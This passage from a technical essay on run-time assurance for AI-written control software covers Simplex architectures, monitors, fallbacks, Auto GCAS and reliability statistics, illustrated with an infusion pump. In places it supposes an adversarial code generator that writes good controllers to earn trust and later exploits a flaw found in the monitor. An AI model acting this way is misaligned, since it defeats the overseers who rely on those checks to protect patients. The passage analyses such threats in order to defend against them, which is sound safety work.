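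Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast between permission rules and the preferences a model learns in training in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. They argue that when an agent exploits a gap in a rule, people can see the violation and fix the rule within hours, whereas learned preferences fail silently. This seems too optimistic about rules. If the pump's rules omitted the case of two open orders, a patient could receive the wrong dose all night without any visible violation.

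The two approaches can be combined. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties to a contract name an "expert", which may be a particular AI model with a fixed prompt. In the travel example, the expert rates hotels from photos and reviews, and the agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock records each rating, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one, though the recorded rating may still be wrong.

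Some effects, such as sending an email, can also wait while a monitor checks them. *Kairos*, a system for AI agents, postpones the decision until an effect would become irreversible, so that the monitor has more evidence. *Kairos* (2026) notes that the monitor must decide at once if the agent needs the effect's real result to continue. A motor command that is due now can't wait either.

Perhaps the safest way to add an AI judge is to let it block effects that the rules permit, but never approve effects that they forbid. Wang and colleagues suggest an extension in this direction, in which a language model flags hazards that the numerical limits don't cover. The judge's mistakes could then never let a forbidden effect through, but they could still stop a necessary one. If the judge wrongly blocked one pump command in 10,000, it would interrupt the infusion eight or nine times a day.

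## What the system does when a check fails

Detecting a wrong pump command protects the patient only if a safe response follows in time. If a monitor only reports the command, the wrong dose continues, and if a mediator blocks it, the motor has no command to follow. An AI judge that wrongly blocks eight or nine commands a day does little harm if a fallback then pumps at the ordered rate, but it could do a lot of harm if the pump stops.

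### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Its software had detected an error and responded in a way that destroyed the rocket.

The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. The software in both tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the specification required a unit that detected any such error to report the failure, store the details and shut down its processor. Both units did this almost simultaneously. The engine nozzles then swivelled to extreme positions and the rocket turned abruptly, as ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) describes. The electrical links between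 the boosters and the core stage broke, which correctly triggered self-destruction.

Shutting down a unit is a reasonable response to a random hardware failure, because the standby unit is probably still working, but it doesn't help with a design error that both units share. The Inquiry Board concluded that the decision to shut down finally proved fatal, and noted that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. They could not be restarted because orientation is too hard to recalculate in flight.

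The failed calculation wasn't needed during the flight. It aligned the units before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running briefly after liftoff so that crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation but kept the feature. Engineers had also found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left the others unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those values could not get too large.

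A second copy of an AI-written pump controller would be a poor fallback for the same reason as the standby unit. If the first copy has defect A, the overdose after an occlusion alarm, the second copy has it too.

### How quickly the response has to come

With defect A, the pump delivers 50 mL/h, or about 0.014 mL each second. The total depends on how long the wrong rate lasts:

| Time until the rate is corrected | Volume delivered | Time to deliver it at the ordered 5 mL/h |
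|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.014 mL | 10 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 4.2 mL | 50 minutes |

If the pump checks every five minutes instead of every second, the patient may therefore receive 300 times as much drug before the pump detects the error. The response takes time too. If a monitor checks every second but can only sound an alarm, the patient still receives 4.2 mL when the nurse takes five minutes to arrive.

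Suppose doctors judge that a patient can safely receive 1 mL more than ordered. Defect A delivers an extra 45 mL/h, so the pump has 80 seconds to detect the error and correct the rate. Defect B, the mixed-up orders, delivers an extra 3 mL/h, which leaves 20 minutes. A five-minute check would be fast enough for defect B but much too slow for defect A.

### When stopping is harmful

Stopping the pump's motor ends an overdose immediately. This is probably the right response for a patient receiving morphine after an operation, because any pain that returns is less dangerous than too much morphine, which can stop the patient's breathing. But a patient in intensive care may depend on a drug that maintains blood pressure and wears off within minutes. If the pump stops, that patient could die before anyone restarts it, so a moderate overdose for a minute might be less dangerous.

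The safe response therefore depends on the drug and the patient, and also on the machine. A car can usually pull over and stop, but an airliner has to keep flying.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general solution, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The architecture combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

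In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but can't add, delete or change any. A verified component then checks that the list is in order, which takes much less work than sorting it. If the list is out of order or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it, so the result is always correct.

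In a control system, it is often impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore checks where the command would lead:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. If the fallback could still recover from that state, the system executes the command.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

When the fallback takes over, the system can still recover, because the monitor checked for this before allowing the previous command. The monitor doesn't need to evaluate whether the untrusted controller's commands are good.

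Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and performs well in many conditions. The secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The design works only if the monitor and the fallback always run on time and faults in the untrusted controller can't corrupt them. A sandbox and a fixed schedule can ensure this. The fallback must also work correctly despite every fault the designers assume can occur.

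### States from which the fallback can recover

A state can look perfectly safe when it is already too late to prevent an accident. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall, and its fallback can brake at 5 m/s². The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres.

At 45 metres from the wall, the fallback can still stop the car. If the monitor next checks half a second later, the car has travelled another 10 metres and is 35 metres from the wall. Even at full braking, it will hit the wall at about 7 m/s. The monitor therefore has to hand over control at least 50 metres from the wall, or earlier if the untrusted controller might accelerate between checks.

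In general, if d is the distance to the wall, v the speed, b the braking rate and τ the time between checks, a car at constant speed may continue only if:

d − vτ ≥ v²/(2b).

Finding the recoverable states is harder for more complex machines. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety ...*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built Simplex systems around neural networks for a balancing pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, they calculated a region of states from which the fallback could always restore balance. The rover's surroundings were too varied to describe with equations, so they set limits on quantities such as its speed and distance from obstacles. Such limits are easier to write, but it is harder to show that the fallback can recover from every state within them.

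Switching back to the untrusted controller also needs care. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. One remedy is to switch back only when the system is well inside the safe region, so that a small disturbance does not trigger another switch. In the pump, a controller with defect A might command 50 mL/h again as soon as it regained control, so keeping it disconnected until a nurse has checked the pump would be sensible.

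A fallback also protects only against dangers the monitor checks for. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested simulated cars whose planners skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up their fuel budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults. The cars completed about 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor.

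A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised this to about 73%, over 108 runs with each method.

### Black-Box Simplex

Ordinary Simplex requires engineers to prove in advance that the fallback is safe, and for many machines there is no standard way to do this. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check at run time. Neither controller has to be correct. At each step:

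1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. A second unverified controller plans a sequence that starts with this command and ends with one that the system can safely repeat forever, such as staying parked.
3. A trusted decision module simulates the whole sequence, or calculates every state it could lead to if there are disturbances such as wind.
4. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it in place of the old one. If not, or if the check takes too long, it keeps the old one.
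5. The system executes the next command in the stored sequence.

Suppose the car is now 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the controller proposes accelerating at 4 m/s² for half a second. The car would then be 49.5 metres from the wall at 22 m/s and would need 48.4 metres to stop. The plan "accelerate, then brake" is safe, so the module accepts it and the car accelerates.

The controller then proposes the same acceleration again. That would leave the car 38 metres from the wall at 24 m/s, and it would need 57.6 metres to stop. The module rejects the new plan and follows the rest of the old one, and the car stops about a metre from the wall.

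This always works because the system starts with a safe sequence, the rest of a safe sequence is still safe after each command, and the module replaces it only with another safe sequence. Formally, let f(x, u, w) be the state that follows state x after command u and disturbance w. Command u is recoverable in state x if a permanently safe sequence exists from f(x, u, w) for every possible w.

The guarantee depends on a safe first sequence, a correct decision module, and an accurate model of the machine and its disturbances. If the car's brakes are weaker than modelled, the car soon uses up the extra metre.

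A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the safety theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second result about when the untrusted controller keeps full control. All its commands must be recoverable, the planner must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe sequence.

They also tested the method in a simulation in which neural networks steered F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks had direct control. With the decision module, 15 aircraft crossed the circle and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

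A command that a pump can safely repeat forever is harder to find, because even the correct rate eventually empties the syringe. A pump's plan can realistically cover only the time until a nurse arrives.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends Simplex as the run-time protection for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. The paper is a research agenda and does not test such a system. Aviation has a standard for designs of this kind, ASTM F3269.

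### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of the F-16 fighter works similarly, except that the untrusted controller is a human pilot. Pilots can lose consciousness under high g-forces, become disoriented, or concentrate too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

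The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* describes a ground collision avoidance system with a monitor and a controller. The monitor uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored map of the terrain to predict a collision. At the last moment, the controller flies the escape manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. The system then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

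Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that this was not enough because the warnings were prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot couldn't respond, and even a conscious pilot might misunderstand the warning or fly the wrong manoeuvre.

An automatic manoeuvre can also be a nuisance if it starts too early. In flight tests, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. The designers measured the time from when pilots no longer considered a recovery premature to when the aircraft's best recovery would just clear the ground. The system has to act within this interval, which they called the nuisance budget. Even a short delay matters, because an aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 250 m/s loses about 180 metres of height each second.

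The designers ranked three rules: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision is the system's purpose, but it comes last because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots switch it off. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms was the main reason the pilots trusted the system.

The US Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died in crashes of this kind in the last two months of that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). An older Lockheed Martin web page gives the same numbers, so the count may leave out recent cases.

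Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgment is fairly convincing when the pilot was unconscious, as was the trainee in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. But a count of saves doesn't show how often the system acted needlessly or failed to prevent a crash. The often quoted 98% is the share of past crashes that the designers intended the system to prevent, not a measured success rate.

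Israel's air force now plans to install Auto GCAS on its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS ...*.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than a pump in one respect. The ground stays where the map shows it, and the same manoeuvre is right for almost every pilot, while the right pumping rate varies widely between patients.

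### A generator that keeps trying

If a mediator rejects an AI-written controller's proposal, the controller can make another. This is harmless if the mediator compares each proposed rate with a reliable copy of the order, because a proposal of 50 mL/h will never match an order for 5 mL/h. It can be dangerous if the check is a statistical test or an AI judge that sometimes makes mistakes, because an unsafe proposal may pass after repeated attempts.

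Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a test that wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals. Suppose a generator makes only bad proposals, and the test's errors are independent. The chance that the test admits at least one in k tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

This probability is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. It rises with repeated tries even if the generator isn't adversarial, and many AI systems normally work by trying repeatedly.

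The chance of at least one error depends on how the errors are related. If the test errs on every proposal or on none, the chance stays at 5% however many tries there are. At the other extreme, if no two errors ever occur together, the chance is 50% for 10 tries and 100% for 20. So a 5% error rate per proposal gives little protection unless something limits the number of tries or shows how the errors are related.

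The remedy is for the mediator to decide which actions are allowed before it looks at any proposal. For example, it might calculate that every rate from 4.8 to 5.2 mL/h is safe for the next second. However many proposals the controller then makes, it can get an unsafe rate accepted only if the range already contains one, so the error rate that matters is the chance that the range contains any unsafe rate.

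Formally, let V(x) be the set of viable actions in state x, meaning those that keep the contract and leave the fallback able to recover. Let A be the set that the mediator has certified. The mediator fails if A contains any action outside V(x). Wan and colleagues prove that, at any one step:

the highest chance, over all generators, of executing a nonviable proposal = the chance that A is not contained in V(x).

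The system executes only proposals in A, so it can execute a nonviable proposal only if A contains one. If A does contain one, a generator that knew the true state and every measurement error could pick it. Certifying all of A is therefore necessary and sufficient for a limit on executing nonviable proposals that holds for every generator. It isn't strictly necessary for safety, because a nonviable action may be harmless.

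Over T steps, let α₁ to α_T be upper limits on the chance of failure at each step, and let η be the chance that the design's own safety argument fails. Then:

chance of breaking the contract ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

This limit stays the same if somebody replaces the generator, even during a run and even with an adversarial one. A worse generator makes the system use the fallback more often, but does not raise the limit. The result rests on several assumptions:

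- The generator has no other route to the motor, and the system uses the fallback whenever a proposal is outside A.
- Nothing the generator reports can enlarge A. For example, the mediator can't skip a check because the controller reports high confidence.
- The limits α₁ to α_T hold for every history that any generator could produce.
- Except with probability η, the system keeps the contract if it executes only viable proposals and enters the fallback only when every earlier certified set was sound.
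- There is a single mediator between the generator and the machine.
- The sets meet a technical condition that lets one assign probabilities to them, which is automatic when the number of possible actions is finite.

The sum can grow quickly. If a pump sends 86,400 commands a day, a one-in-a-million risk at each step gives a limit of 8.6% a day. Wan and colleagues avoid this by having the mediator keep the set of states that its measurements have not ruled out, and certify only actions viable in all of them. If the true state stays in that set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − Γ, and fixed rules then determine A, the limit is Γ + η.

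The mediator has to consider all its uncertain measurements together. If each of 13 independent measurements has a range that contains the true value 95% of the time, all 13 ranges are right at once only about 51% of the time.

Simplex is a special case in which the controller makes one proposal per step and the monitor knows the exact state, leaving only η. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the viable actions or build the fallback, and the paper includes no experiments. In practice, most of the difficulty is probably in making η small.

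### States the monitor can't tell apart

A monitor that receives only motor commands can't distinguish a patient whose doctor ordered 8 mL/h from one whose doctor ordered 5 mL/h. If it permits 8 mL/h 95% of the time for the first patient, it will do the same for the second.

Wan and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on error. Let x be the state in which 8 mL/h is viable and x′ the state in which it is not. Define:

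- α as an upper limit on the chance, in state x′, that the certified set contains a nonviable action;
- β as an upper limit on the chance, in state x, that the set leaves out 8 mL/h;
- δ as the largest difference between the two states in the probability of anything the monitor can observe.

Then:

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof compares the probability that the monitor permits 8 mL/h in states x′ and x. In x′, permitting it is an error, so the probability is at most α. In x, the probability is at most δ higher, so it is at most α + δ. It must also be at least 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

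For the monitor that sees only motor commands, δ is 0, so the two error rates must add up to at least 100%. If the nurse scans the patient's wristband, and the scan identifies the right order 99% of the time in either case, δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The error rates must then add up to at least 2%, and better software can't lower that minimum without better information.

The bound assumes that the true state doesn't change during the decision and that the monitor follows a fixed method for gathering data and deciding, though its steps may depend on earlier observations. δ has to cover everything the decision uses, including any random numbers. The bound holds for any kind of measurement noise. Repeated measurements may increase δ if each one helps a little to distinguish the two states, but not if the states always look the same.

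The system can still be safe if the designers rule out one of the states in advance, for instance by preventing the pump from having two open orders. The monitor can also permit only actions acceptable in both states. If there are none, it has to use the fallback, which must be safe in both.

### A fallback for the pump

For defect A, the fallback can be very simple. It reads the current order from the component that receives orders from the hospital, pumps at the ordered rate and sounds an alarm. Engineers can verify such a small program thoroughly and keep it when an AI system regenerates the controller. A mistaken rejection then does the patient almost no harm.

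The same fallback works for defect C, in which the controller stops sending commands. The fallback can take over as soon as the monitor's five-second deadline passes.

Defect B is harder to handle if the pump has two open orders and nobody has scanned the patient's wristband, because the fallback can't determine whether to deliver 5 or 8 mL/h. If both patients could tolerate 5 mL/h for ten minutes, the pump could use that rate while the alarm brings a nurse. If one of them couldn't, no setting would be safe for both, and the pump should not start the infusion until somebody has confirmed the order.

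Defect D leaks patient records, but the dose is correct, so the sandbox can block the connection and report it without interrupting the infusion. However, the attempted leak is a reason to suspect the rest of the controller, so the pump might switch to the fallback. Switching is a reasonable precaution if the fallback delivers the ordered rate, but it is dangerous if the fallback can only stop the motor.

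## How much reliability each kind of evidence can support

Monitors, mediators and fallbacks can fail too, so engineers have to estimate how often a pump will harm someone despite them. For the most dangerous failures, the target may be as low as the limit for airliners, about one failure in a billion hours. Test hours, years in service, proofs and reviews all provide some evidence about the rate of harm, but they support very different claims.

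### Hours without a failure

Software doesn't wear out, but its failures look random because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), assume that each input has the same small probability of triggering a failure. The probability of running for n hours without a failure is then very nearly e^(−λn), where λ is the failure rate per hour.

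Suppose a program has run for n hours without failing. To find the highest rate that fits this record reasonably well, set the chance of such a record to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20/n ≈ 3/n.

If software runs for n hours without failing, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n per hour. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one failure in that time would have been more than 95%.

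| Rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342 years |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The calculation also assumes that the inputs resemble those in real use, that somebody notices every failure, and that the program stays the same.

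Butler and Finelli conclude that testing alone can't establish the failure rates that aircraft require. They calculate that if the probability of failure over a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

Fixing bugs during the test doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in one program's failure data and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years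 of running.

Faster testing helps if a system receives few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach Butler and Finelli's target, but one with an input every second, like the pump controller, would need 114,000 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but that people then have to trust the simulator and the program that judges the results.

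### What earlier evidence adds

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate what somebody with no prior opinion of a program should expect after it runs for n hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the chance of t more failure-free hours is n/(n + t). The chance of another n failure-free hours is therefore only 50%, and anyone who puts it higher needs reasons from outside the test.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that aircraft makers have such reasons. They examine how the software was designed and built, which may justify, say, 95% confidence that it contains no faults at all. A clean test is then worth much more. Let x be the chance that faulty software would get through n hours without failing. After n clean hours, the chance of a failure in the next n is:

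0.05(x − x²)/(0.95 + 0.05x).

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the software has no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing. The chance that it fails in the next n hours is at most about 1.3%, whatever its failure rate would be if it did have faults. For an assessor with no prior opinion, the chance is 50%. Over the next 10n hours, the same method gives the first assessor at most a 3.6% chance of failure, so Bloomfield and Rushby treat n failure-free hours as grounds for expecting about 10n more.

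Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with a method called bootstrapping. In its first year, a new product may run for only 100,000 hours in total, so 10,000 hours of testing could be enough. Each year's record then supports a larger fleet the next year. This gives good reason to expect no failure in the coming year, which is a weaker claim than a failure rate of one in a billion. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users face more risk, but consider it acceptable if the prior confidence is justified.

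It is hard to become confident from a development method's track record that its next product will be as reliable as required. If the method has produced such a product n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will do so next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming no prior opinion of the method. Reaching 95% would take 18 successes in a row. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

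The reliability engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available, so no single numerical limit applies to all software. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, noting that people often credited them with such a limit.

### A new controller every week

Suppose 1,000 pumps run all the time, and an AI system regenerates their controller every week. Each version runs for a total of 168,000 hours. If no pump fails, this supports a failure rate below 3/168,000, or about 2 in 100,000 per hour, which would still allow about three failures a week across the fleet. The evidence is complete only when the manufacturer is about to replace the version. If each hospital had its own version on 20 pumps, a week without failures would support only a rate below about 1 in 1,000 per hour.

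After a year, the fleet has run for 8.7 million hours, but with 52 different programs. The combined hours would give some evidence about the average version but little about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the new version for a long time.

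The manufacturer could instead treat the generator as a development method and count each week without a failure as a success. After 52 successes, the formula gives a 53/54 chance that the next version also runs for a week without a failure, which leaves a risk of about 2% that at least one pump fails. This assumes that the AI supplier hasn't changed the model and that the generator isn't adversarial, since an adversarial generator could write 52 good controllers to earn trust and then write a bad one.

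*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a cautious way to use an old system's failure history when assessing a replacement that people believe to be better. To apply this method to a controller that is regenerated every week, somebody would need grounds each week for believing that the new version is better than the one it replaces.

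### A monitor that stays the same

If the pump's monitor doesn't change, its operating hours keep adding up. After five years on 1,000 pumps, it will have run for almost 44 million hours. If it never crashed or raised a false alarm in that time, the rate of such failures is probably below 7 in 100 million per hour.

Those hours provide much less evidence about whether the monitor catches dangerous commands, because it may have received very few. If the controllers sent 30 in five years and the monitor caught them all, it might still miss up to about 10% of such commands. Engineers can add evidence by sending it dangerous commands in tests. About 30,000 successes without a miss would support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, but only if the test commands resemble those that real controllers would send.

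A monitor's operating history counts as evidence of its reliability only if its machine code, rules and hardware stay the same and its surroundings remain similar. The last condition is the hardest to meet because the controller is part of those surroundings, and a new controller may make mistakes that no earlier one made. A proof that the monitor handles every possible command correctly avoids this difficulty, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

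### Why two failure rates can't be multiplied

Two separately written programs that each miss 1 in 1,000 dangerous situations can both miss the same situation much more often than one time in a million, the rate expected if their failures were fully independent. Suppose 1% of the situations are hard, and each program misses 10% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each then misses 1 in 1,000 overall. If their errors are independent within the hard cases, both miss 1% × 10% × 10% of all situations, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the fully independent rate.

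Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. AI reviewers with shared blind spots raise the same problem.

When failure rates are very low, testing can't rule out correlated failures between two versions of a program. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the failures are correlated, the true figure might be once in 10 million hours, but a century of testing would probably show no joint failure at either rate.

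### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, identify a case in which one can multiply probabilities. They began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

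Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then:

chance that the system fails on a demand ≤ pA × pB.

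If A fails, the demand was probably hard, so an ordinary second program is more likely to fail too. But B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands, so a hard demand doesn't change the chance that B is perfect. That is why one can multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect, but not by B's failure rate.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and one mistake could make both estimates wrong. For example, the designers of both channels may have misunderstood the same requirement. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out that the simple product doesn't deal with such links between an assessor's beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby's solution is to set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels and to assume that the system then always fails. If PA and PB are the assessors' estimates when there is no common fault, the limit becomes:

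C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

They suggest that C = 1 in 100,000, PA = 1 in 1,000 and PB = 1 in 100 would be plausible and cautious for a well-designed system. The product of PA and PB is 1 in 100,000, and adding C gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. Making both channels ten times better would only roughly halve the total, because C would stay the same.

A pump monitor works a little differently, since the controller runs all the time instead of waiting for a demand. The corresponding limit on the rate of undetected failures is:

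M + F × PB,

where F is the controller's failure rate, PB the chance that the monitor is imperfect, and M the rate of failures caused by anything they share, such as a sensor. Suppose F is 2 in 100,000 per hour, PB is 1 in 1,000 and M is 1 in 100 million per hour. The limit is then 3 in 100 million per hour, far better than the controller's weekly record could support by itself. However, the manufacturer has that record only after the week is over. Before then, the value of F has to come from tests of the new version.

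The formula also assumes that the controller's failures don't depend on whether the monitor has a flaw. An adversarial generator could study the monitor and send a dangerous command only if it found a flaw to exploit. In that case a low F offers no reassurance, and only PB reliably limits the chance that such an attack succeeds.

### The separate cost of false alarms

Adding a monitor reduces the number of missed failures but introduces false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the two risks separately and add them:

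risk per hour = (cost of a missed failure × rate of missed failures) + (cost of a false alarm × rate of false alarms).

A more reliable controller does not reduce the risk from the monitor's false alarms. If a false alarm can be very harmful, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the chance that the monitor is imperfect in this respect may have to be as low as one in a million. A single false alarm in testing would prove the monitor imperfect, but if extensive, realistic tests produce none, a chance of about 1 in 1,000 may be enough.

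A run-time monitor that works exactly as specified can still cause harm if its rule is a poor sign of danger. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. The aircraft really was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but the monitor's rule treated such rates as implausible and as a sign of a faulty data connection, so it triggered a reset that temporarily switched off the displays.

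Suppressing alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to prevent false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would rather have monitored how the fuel was distributed, which would have revealed the problem earlier.

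In the pump, the cost of a false alarm depends mainly on whether the fallback can keep delivering the ordered dose.

### What a passed review is worth

A passed source review supports no particular failure rate. It can make a defect less likely, but it doesn't show how often a remaining defect would cause a failure. If d is the chance of a dangerous defect before the review and m the chance that the reviewer misses it, the chance after a pass is:

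dm/(dm + 1 − d).

Suppose a program has a 20% chance of containing a defect before review. If it passes a reviewer who misses half of all defects, that chance falls to about 11%. Passing a reviewer who misses 0.8%, as Farrag's AI reviewers did, would reduce it to about 0.2%, but those reviewers read short functions, not control software. Both figures assume that reviewers always pass correct code. Converting either figure into a failure rate requires knowing how often the defect would be triggered.

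Littlewood and Strigini likewise treat good development practice in general as evidence that the software may be free of faults, not as evidence that it fails less than once in a certain number of hours. In 2011 they complained that users of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, still disagreed about how much reliability they could claim for software built by its recommended methods. Their 1993 paper quotes the aviation software standard DO-178, which set no numerical limits for software errors because no available method gave results that could be trusted enough.

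### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. For the pump, the main claim might be that dangerous doses occur less than once in ten million hours. The smaller claims might be that the mediator controls every route to the motor, that its rules are right, that its code follows them, and that the fallback works in time. Isolation tests, a clinical review, a proof and measurements would support these claims, in that order. Source review of the mediator would help support several of them.

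The case must also account for doubt about each claim. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule for two-channel systems: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too, they can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

The remaining 15% matters a great deal. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but know nothing about how often it fails if they are wrong. A cautious assessor has to assume that it would then fail on every demand, so the overall chance of failure on a given demand could be as high as 1.01%, almost all of it from the 1% chance that the engineers are wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) formally analyse cautious claims of this kind in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability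 of Software-Based Systems*.

### Layers of run-time checks around AI

Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody understands the inner workings of AI components well enough to show that they are free of faults. They therefore recommend trusting these components as little as possible and surrounding them with layers of run-time checks, the last of which should be conventional software or hardware backed by strong evidence. The same approach can apply to AI-written code, since it doesn't matter how the AI system produced the code if a trustworthy tool can verify it.

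Their model is a nuclear power station. A control system runs the plant from day to day, a limitation system intervenes if conditions start to leave the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if conditions do leave it. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system makes expensive emergency shutdowns rarer. In a machine that uses AI, a separate AI safety system could act as the limitation system even though the evidence for it is weak, because the final safety claim doesn't depend on it.

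This works only if the last layer can detect danger without AI. A conventional navigation system can detect when a drone has left its permitted airspace. A self-driving car is harder to safeguard, because checking its steering helps little if the AI vision system has failed to detect a pedestrian. A simple emergency brake that doesn't use AI can prevent some collisions, but it may brake late, abruptly or unnecessarily.

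The pump is closer to the drone, since its mediator needs no AI. An AI judge could serve as an additional layer.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend checking less critical claims at run time, because a failed check gives early warning that part of the assurance case may be wrong. The pumps could report how often their mediators reject a command. A sudden increase after an update would be a good reason to withdraw the new controller, even if the fallback had protected every patient so far.

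## Approval of AI-written software in aviation

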